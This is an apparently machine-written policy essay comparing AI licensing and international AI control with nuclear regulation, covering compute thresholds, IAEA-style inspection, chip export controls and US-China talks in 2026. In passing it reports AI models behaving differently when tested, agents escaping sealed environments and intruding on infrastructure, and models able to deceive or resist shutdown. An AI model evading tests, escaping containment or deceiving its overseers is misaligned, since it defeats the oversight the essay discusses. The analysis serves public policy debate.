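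The November elections improved the prospects for a law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the new Democratic majorities at at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trump could still veto a bill, and if every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. Democrats also disagree among themselves, and AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers had reached no consensus on the core ideas. A Republican co-author of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that was already moving, had not accepted its latest changes, which would require audits when AI systems help build their successors.

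### When a licence should begin to apply

A threshold based on compute is the easiest to enforce, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an earlier Senate bill, covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. But better methods let developers get the same abilities from less compute, so a fixed threshold will eventually miss dangerous models. The bill partly deals with this by letting the energy secretary propose a new definition.

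Capability is closer to what the public cares about, but nobody can measure it reliably before the model exists. Verbal definitions are also harder to apply than numerical thresholds. In their first summary, Sanders and Casar counted a system as superintelligent if it could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. When they unveiled the bill, the definition required a system to exceed people across most domains or be able to destroy or disempower humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. They would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people. Anthropic already lists models that deceive their creators among its business risks, so a strict official could read this as banning models now on sale.

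Timing matters more than the choice of measure. A licence that applies only at release comes too late to prevent accidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei's June proposal had this gap, though it required companies to report accidents and protect their model weights. His November version closes much of the gap by letting regulators stop training and in-house use. Sanders and Casar would intervene earliest, before a developer has spent so much money that a refusal becomes difficult.

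### Can anyone test for safety?

Opponents of licensing object that there is no accepted test for a safe AI model. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Amodei makes a milder objection, based on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy. He writes that if a company fixes a list of requirements in advance, those that hardly matter may take up 95 per cent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. Congress rarely revises a law as quickly as a company can revise its policy.

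Nuclear regulators began with a similar problem. They licensed reactors case by case and did not adopt numerical safety goals until 1986, 32 years after Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act. To make up for what they did not know, they kept early reactors away from cities and required strong containment buildings, so that a mistake in the calculations would do less harm. AI developers can similarly release a model to a few users first or test it in a sealed environment. But several sealed environments failed in 2026, so they are much weaker protection than a reactor's containment building.

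Unlike reactors, some AI models can also behave differently when they are being inspected. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses during safety tests sometimes included remarks that it was probably being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. Tests are still useful because they can reveal dangerous behaviour. If a model helps a tester design a virus, a regulator has a sound reason to refuse a licence. If it does not, the regulator knows only that these testers did not succeed.

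Licensing therefore makes sense only if careful work can make a frontier model safe enough to approve. Amodei believes it can, and argues that how large the risk is depends on what developers and governments do. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for a company racing towards superintelligence. Someone who shares his doubts about stronger systems has good reason to prefer a ban, since no available test could show that a superintelligent model was safe enough to license.

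### The cost of waiting

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took almost four years, from March 2008 to February 2012, to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. A frontier model would be obsolete before a review that long ended and it could go on sale. Amodei complains that drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and warns that AI could overwhelm the agencies with new candidates.

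An AI review need not take as long, because regulators do not have to assess a building site or wait for patients to recover. The government cleared GPT-5.6 for general sale less than two weeks after its limited launch. A law could also set a deadline, though Congress would have to decide what happens if the agency misses it. Allowing the model to go on sale would mean that an understaffed agency approves models by default, while keeping it off the market would let officials block it indefinitely by doing nothing.

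Amodei also intends his waiting period to cause some delay, so that models don't speed up the development of their successors faster than people can check them. Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, though Amodei said it might lengthen this. The gap between 14 days and the 60-day minimum he recommends is a fair measure of how much restraint he thinks one company can show before a law binds its rivals.

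### Who would control the regulator?

A regulator may come to serve the companies it is supposed to supervise, which economists call regulatory capture. In October 2025 Sacks accused Jack Clark of Anthropic of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei were not faking their fears. He is probably right, but sincere people can also write rules that new competitors cannot afford to follow.

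Amodei would apply his rules only to frontier companies, which spares small ones until they become serious competitors. Jayapal would require even the smallest AI company to have a charter, which could protect incumbents more, although she would also break up the largest. Just Security finds a different form of regulatory capture in the June order, which has officials design the framework "with AI developers" and no other group. Leading companies could then help decide who counts as a trusted partner, a term the order does not define.

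Aviation, Amodei's preferred model, also shows the risk of relying on a company to help certify its own product. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency would depend on developers' knowledge at least as much. Private testers would add another risk if developers could choose and pay them, because a strict tester might lose customers to a lenient one. The government could reduce that risk by assigning the testers itself.

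Politicians can also misuse the power to license models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats. A president could also approve a model from a company his family had invested in while holding back a rival's, or demand changes to a model's political answers before approving it. These cases are hypothetical, and the think tank accepts that the government's action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But outsiders cannot tell whether a refusal is legitimate or corrupt while the rules and decisions stay secret.

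An independent commission is the traditional protection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members with fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. But in June 2025, Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, without publicly accusing him of misconduct. If a president can do that, fixed terms protect a regulator much less than they seem to.

The Center for American Progress asks Congress for clear procedures and only a temporary power to restrict a model. Officials would have to disclose each restriction, the company could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overturn it. The government could publish its rules and still have good reason to keep the exact test questions secret, because developers who knew them could train a model to pass. That reason does not apply to the level of risk that leads to a refusal, the deadline for a decision or the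 definition of a trusted partner.

Judicial review would force officials to give reasons, and a judge can examine classified evidence in private. The process would still be slow, and a model may be out of date before its developer wins. Judges also tend to defer to officials on national security. Even so, officials would be less likely to engage in the most blatant favouritism if they might have to explain a refusal in court.

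Congress would have to provide for that review explicitly. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, one of the laws the government relied on against Anthropic in June, exempts decisions made under it from the usual rules for challenging an agency in court, though a company can still bring constitutional claims. If Congress created a fair licensing system but left export-control powers unchanged, officials who disliked an approval could still take the model off the market by letter. The Center for American Progress therefore wants its safeguards to apply whichever legal power the government uses.

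## International control of materials and development

An American licence would not bind a developer in China, just as the Atomic Energy Act could not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Diplomats have proposed three ways to control dangerous nuclear work across borders. An international body could own all of it, as the United States proposed in 1946. Governments can run their own programmes and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Or a treaty can limit which countries may hold the weapon, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty has done since 1970.

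| Model | Who runs the dangerous plants | What counts as a breach | A version for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **International ownership** | An international authority | Any plant the authority does not own | One international project that alone may train frontier models |
| **Inspection** | Governments and companies | Missing material, or a hidden plant | Inspectors in national data centres |
| **Limits on holders** | Governments and companies | A weapon held by a country that promised not to have one | Advanced chips only for approved countries |

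The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so most countries are subject to both the treaty and the agency's inspections. No government has ever transferred ownership of its nuclear weapons plants to an international body.

### The plans of 1946

In January 1946 the US secretary of state asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, for a policy on the international control of atomic energy. Acheson gave the technical work to a panel of five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, and Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the physics. The government published the result, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, in March.

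The consultants first considered letting nations run their own nuclear plants under inspection, but decided that this would fail. An enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so inspectors would have to track the material through the whole plant and guess at the managers' intentions. Governments would also race to build such plants in case the agreement collapsed. The consultants also doubted that good scientists would want careers as inspectors.

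The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority, rather than individual countries, do the dangerous nuclear work. It would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make significant amounts of fissile material. Countries could still do safer work, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine. The Authority's staff would also study weapons so that they could recognise weapons work elsewhere.

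Ownership by the Authority would make inspection much easier. Any enrichment plant outside the Authority would be illegal, whatever its owner meant to do with it, so inspectors would only have to find it. The consultants also wanted to spread the Authority's plants among several countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would have plants too, and would have time to respond before that government could turn the material into bombs.

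President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the idea to the United Nations that June. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months. At the end of December the UN's atomic commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A Soviet veto in the Security Council in 1948 ended its prospects.

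Some people blamed Baruch for the plan's failure. Acheson thought the fight over the veto was pointless, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were. Others blamed the order of the steps, which would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign surveyors while the Americans kept their bombs. Another explanation is that Stalin would have refused any plan. He had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and the first Soviet reactor started up five days before the December vote.

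Stalin's determination probably mattered most, since a different voting rule would not have persuaded a secretive dictatorship to let foreign managers into its mines. But nobody made him a better offer, and the US Senate might well have rejected one.

### How inspectors look for a missing bomb

The IAEA, which began work in 1957, uses the approach that Lilienthal's consultants had rejected, in which governments and companies own the nuclear plants and the Agency inspects them.

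The inspectors work much like auditors. A plant's operator declares how much nuclear material it holds, receives and ships. Inspectors weigh and sample some of it, put seals on containers and leave cameras running between visits. They add the year's deliveries to the opening stock, subtract what left the plant, and compare the result with the amount on site.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency try to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount from which someone might make one bomb. The Agency sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, which needs further processing, the figure is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. The Agency aims to notice within about a month if someone takes material that could go almost straight into a weapon, and within a year if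 they take low-enriched uranium.

Accounting alone cannot meet these goals at the largest plants. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent amounts to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The Agency therefore also needs the seals, cameras and frequent visits.

Hidden plants are a bigger problem. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly working on enrichment, partly at a site they had regularly visited. The Agency then drew up an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and take dust samples, which can reveal undeclared work. Most countries have since accepted it. In North Korea, samples taken in 1992 suggested that the government had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The inspectors were right, but they could only report their findings. In 2003 North Korea announced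 that it was leaving the treaty, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

### Chips beside fissile material

Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel whose members supply countries that want electricity and refuse those that want bombs. A cartel works only while its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. The closest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. Nvidia dominates the design of the best chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their production but depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. McNamara (2024) suggested in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that governments could track the chips used for training much as they track weapons-grade uranium or plutonium.

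#### How many chips make a frontier model?

Suppose a treaty required permission for any training run of more than 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice.

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of work for one chip
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day = about 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 100 days = about 29,000 chips

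Training the model would take one chip almost 8,000 years, so a developer links 29,000 chips and finishes in 100 days. Including servers and cooling, each chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the cluster would use about 40 megawatts, enough to power more than 30,000 American homes.

Satellites can photograph an AI data center, its cooling equipment and its power lines. Manufacturers' records would show who bought the chips, and inspectors inside the building could count them, check how cables connect them and read the electricity meters. A cluster of 29,000 chips would be harder to conceal than 8 kilograms of plutonium, which would fit in a small bag.

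The inspectors could not tell from any of this what the chips were computing. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and a developer can switch between the two. To tell the difference, inspectors would need the developer's records or monitoring software on its machines, which might expose trade secrets to a rival.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors used a physical measurement to verify a nuclear treaty. The 1987 treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable way to detect that an AI system will do harm, because researchers cannot yet read a model's internal workings well enough to convince other experts.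 Counting chips is also a physical measurement, but inspectors can use it only to estimate how large a model a country could train, not how dangerous the model would be.

Inspectors would also have little time. A country with 290,000 such chips could finish the same run in ten days. Inspectors who came once a month might arrive after the developer had trained the model and copied its weights elsewhere.

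#### Better methods

The table shows what would happen to the example cluster if better training methods cut the compute needed to a tenth, then to a hundredth.

| Operations needed | Chips for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

A satellite would probably miss the smallest of these clusters, which could fit in an ordinary commercial building. Governments could lower the legal threshold to keep up, but they would then have to inspect universities, hospitals and many small companies. Weapons designers have also learnt to make bombs with less plutonium, and some critics consider the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms too high. A bomb still needs kilograms of material, but nobody knows how little compute could produce a dangerous model.

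Better methods also help developers who obey the rules, so the best-equipped developers would probably stay ahead. Chip controls might therefore slow the most advanced work for years but do little to stop older capabilities from spreading. Horowitz and Kahn similarly think export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up.

#### Scattered, rented and smuggled chips

A developer could also divide the 29,000 chips among 29 sites of 1,000 each. Chips that train one model must keep exchanging results, so training across distant sites would be slower unless the developer used methods that need less communication. But each site would draw only about 1.4 megawatts and look like any other small data centre.

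Some of the sites could be abroad. American rules limited the advanced chips that Chinese companies could buy, but until November 2026 a Chinese developer could rent the same chips in another country. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from overseas rental and another 7 per cent from smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Under that forecast, legal rental would supply more than four times as much compute as smuggling.

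The Commerce Department issued a rule against such rental on 16 November. Lau and colleagues report that a week later it added Megaspeed to a list of companies that face strict limits on buying American technology. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, has been accused of helping restricted chips reach China. Commerce agents had investigated it for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Nvidia has since said that some foreign cloud companies must verify where its chips are.

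American policy has also been inconsistent. By May 2026 the government had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. If these chips performed like the one in the example, they could support about thirty runs of 10^26 operations at once. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted shipments to China of the H200, the best chip it was allowed to sell there. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying Chinese companies had placed few orders because they were developing their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind. In November Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

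One country imposes these controls on another, and the United States does not similarly limit the chips its own companies use. China's commerce ministry said the November rules broke understandings between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures. An international system would have to count chips in both the United States and China. The Chinese government is unlikely to help count them while the United States uses the same information to hold Chinese developers back.

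#### Copied weights

All these measures apply mainly to training. Once a model is trained, its weights can be copied, a problem that inspectors of plutonium and other fissile material do not face. A server with eight advanced chips can run many large open-weight models, so a group that steals or downloads the weights needs only a tiny fraction of the 29,000 chips to run one copy, though it would need far more than eight to run a large team of agents. Distillation also lets a developer gain some of a model's abilities without the weights.

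McNamara doubts that disapproval alone could stop dangerous AI from spreading once a developer has built it, and suggests adding licences and checks. Licences can constrain a company that wants to stay in business, but they have little effect on someone who already has the model files.

### Why only nine countries have the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Nine have them today. Supporters of nuclear-style rules for AI often treat this lower number as proof that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections worked.

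An essay carried by Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, argues that other causes often mattered more:

- **Pressure from allies.** The United States pushed South Korea and Taiwan to give up early weapons programmes by offering protection and trade and threatening to end military support.
- **Force and coercion.** Israel bombed nuclear sites in Iraq and Syria. Libya gave up its programme after long American and British pressure.
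- **Choices at home.** Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive. Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies, and South Africa dismantled its six warheads as apartheid ended.

Four countries outside the original five nuclear powers wanted the bomb enough to withstand international pressure and got it: India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. China and France, which already had the bomb, did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992.

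The treaty's effect is hard to separate from these causes, but it deserves some of the credit, though probably not most. Countries that did not want a bomb had little reason not to sign, so the long list of members exaggerates its effect. But the treaty made the pressure more effective. When South Korea joined in 1975 under American pressure, it made a formal promise to other governments and accepted inspectors who could check it. Inspections also reassured countries that their neighbours were not secretly building bombs. Without the treaty, the United States would probably have had to bargain separately with every worried government.

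The fact that only nine countries have nuclear weapons is less encouraging for AI than it may seem. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons because both already had them and wanted few other countries to have them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let both keep enlarging their own arsenals. A similar treaty for AI could stop a third country from training frontier models, but it would not stop the American and Chinese developers whose systems cause most of the present concern.

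To avoid this weakness, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has suggested that only countries with strong enough domestic regulation should have powerful chips. The United States might not have qualified in late 2026, because its rules for frontier models were mostly voluntary, and it is difficult to see who would have taken its chips away.

The superpowers later agreed to limit their own arsenals. Fujimoto and Benz credit these agreements with removing whole classes of weapons and making war less likely. But the agreements left each side able to destroy the other, and they have not lasted. In 2019 the United States left the treaty that had banned the SS-20 missile, and New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

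### One international project

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024), Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager compare several ways of governing powerful technologies with military uses. They consider industry norms too weak when a developer can gain a lot by ignoring them, and national standards vulnerable to a race to the bottom. Among agreements between countries, they find a strong historical precedent only for non-proliferation combined with norms about use. Verified limits on development would address more of the danger, but verification might prove technically impossible. They also find no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

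Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore think governments should reconsider what they call International Monopoly, which many scholars and policymakers preferred in the early nuclear years. Its main advantage is that it would need less intrusive monitoring, for much the same reason that Lilienthal's consultants gave. If only one project may train frontier models, inspectors don't have to judge whether anyone else's model is safe. They conclude that it is too soon to tell whether non-proliferation, verified limits or monopoly is most feasible.

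An international project, like a national one, would have no investors to satisfy, and it would also end the race among its members. No single president or chief executive would command it, which partly addresses the fear of a coup.

The inspection rule of 1946 does not work well for AI, however. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, no government or company could have had an innocent reason to run an enrichment plant. Under a similar plan for AI, companies would still need large numbers of chips to run the models that people already use. Inspectors would have to make sure that none of these chips were training a forbidden model, and the same problem makes verified limits difficult. The international project could avoid this by owning all the large data centres, but it would then own much of the world's computing industry.

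Lilienthal's idea of spreading the plants among countries would also give less protection if applied to AI. A government that seized an enrichment plant would still have needed months to make bombs. One that seized a data centre holding the project's weights could use the model that day, and keeping copies in several countries would give more governments that opportunity. The project could divide the weights among sites so that no site held a working model, though this would make the model slower to run.

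#### Sovereignty and commercial value

Members of an international project would lose the right to decide for themselves whether to build a technology that might determine their security. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the monopoly might erode national sovereignty. Someone would also have to decide what the project built and who could use it. If the United States and China each had a veto, either could block its decisions. If neither had one, each would have to accept that the other members could outvote it, which the Soviet Union refused to do in 1946.

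Small countries might see this differently, because most have no frontier developer and already depend on decisions made in Washington, San Francisco or Beijing, as the European Union did over Mythos. An international project that gave them a vote could increase their control over AI while reducing American and Chinese control.

Private ownership makes the plan harder to carry out than it was in 1946, when one government owned nearly every important nuclear plant in the world and hardly anyone made money from them. An AI authority would have to buy out, compensate or overrule companies that are investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year. It could reduce the cost by leaving existing products alone and taking over only the training of more powerful models, but investors would still lose the future profits they are paying for.

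Horowitz and Kahn instead recommend standards and agreements like those for civil aviation and telecommunications, which help countries use a widely available technology safely rather than trying to keep it from them. This approach suits ordinary AI products well, but it offers less protection against a model that its developer cannot control, because a standard helps only if someone knows how to meet it.

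### Banning superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence would avoid the question of who should own the most powerful system, because no one would be allowed to build it. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who has worked on nuclear disarmament, argues for a ban in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. In 2025 he joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than 800 other prominent people in calling for one to last until the public consents and scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely.

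Browne long considered nuclear war the greatest danger to humanity, but says that a bomb, unlike a superintelligent system, cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being turned off. Before the first nuclear test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne says AI scientists cannot offer similar reassurance, because nobody knows how to control a system more intelligent than people.

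The comparison shows how much less anyone knows about AI, though it only partly supports Browne. The physicists could calculate how one well-understood reaction would behave, but nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence, so whether it is safe or dangerous remains a matter of judgement. Someone who thinks it could cause human extinction can reasonably say that the people who want to build it should have to prove it is safe.

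He wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home first, then form a coalition of countries to ban it everywhere. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023 and has a respected testing institute, but the institute examines models only if the companies agree. A British ban would have little direct effect, since the leading developers train their models elsewhere. It might still give other countries a law to copy and make the idea look less extreme to their governments.

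Browne argues that every government should be able to support a ban, because no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. This is true if the technology is uncontrollable, but a government that thought it could control superintelligence, or thought a rival was about to build it, might see a decisive advantage in building it. Governments would have to agree about the danger before they could agree about their interests, and in late 2026 they still disagreed about the danger.

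A ban would also need inspectors, a threshold and a definition of what it prohibits. The definition has already been a problem for the domestic ban that Sanders and Casar propose. Countries would keep their chips for permitted work, so a government that broke the ban might need only days or weeks to train a forbidden model of the size in the example. To lengthen that time, members could limit how many chips each country kept in one place, or put some chips under international guard. Either step would make ordinary computing more expensive.

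A successful ban on superintelligence, unlike a monopoly, would leave nothing for a government or official to seize. But it would also deprive people of any medicines and scientific discoveries that a safe superintelligence might have produced.

### Talks between the United States and China

Any of these arrangements would need American and Chinese consent, since companies in the two countries build nearly all the leading models. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to start a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House summary, which calls the subject "super intelligence" because Trump dislikes the word "artificial". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says the summit produced no major breakthroughs,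 though the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

An incident channel resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Both are meant to prevent a mistake from starting a conflict, and neither limits what a country may build. OpenAI's escaped agents show why an incident channel could be useful. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid, the Chinese government might take it for an attack. LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how either government would currently convince the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

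The channel's value would depend on details the governments had not announced, such as which events to report and who would answer the call. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天 expected negotiators to discuss a common way of grading risks, a deadline for reporting incidents and the consequences of failing to report one. A reporting duty would expose each country's mistakes to its main rival, so both governments would be tempted to define an incident narrowly.

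On 10 November Bessent said the next talks would cover sharing model-testing methods and creating the direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this, and according to TechRadar neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. At the same summit Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

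The Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from 聯合新聞網, put the next round of the China-US AI dialogue on 27 November. The status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear in early December, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

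China and the United States are further apart on slowing down. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Chinese experts say Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate want to contain China. Their suspicion has some basis, since Amodei wants to slow the frontier while keeping the American lead. Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador* reports that he puts that lead at six to twelve months, so a pause that kept both countries in their present positions would favor the United States.

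Gao's exception for systems that rewrite their own goals still leaves something to negotiate, because such systems are close to what Browne fears. Chinese experts at the forum also wanted mandatory reporting of incidents. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Gong Ke, another speaker in Hong Kong, said the more immediate task is for the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Florida.
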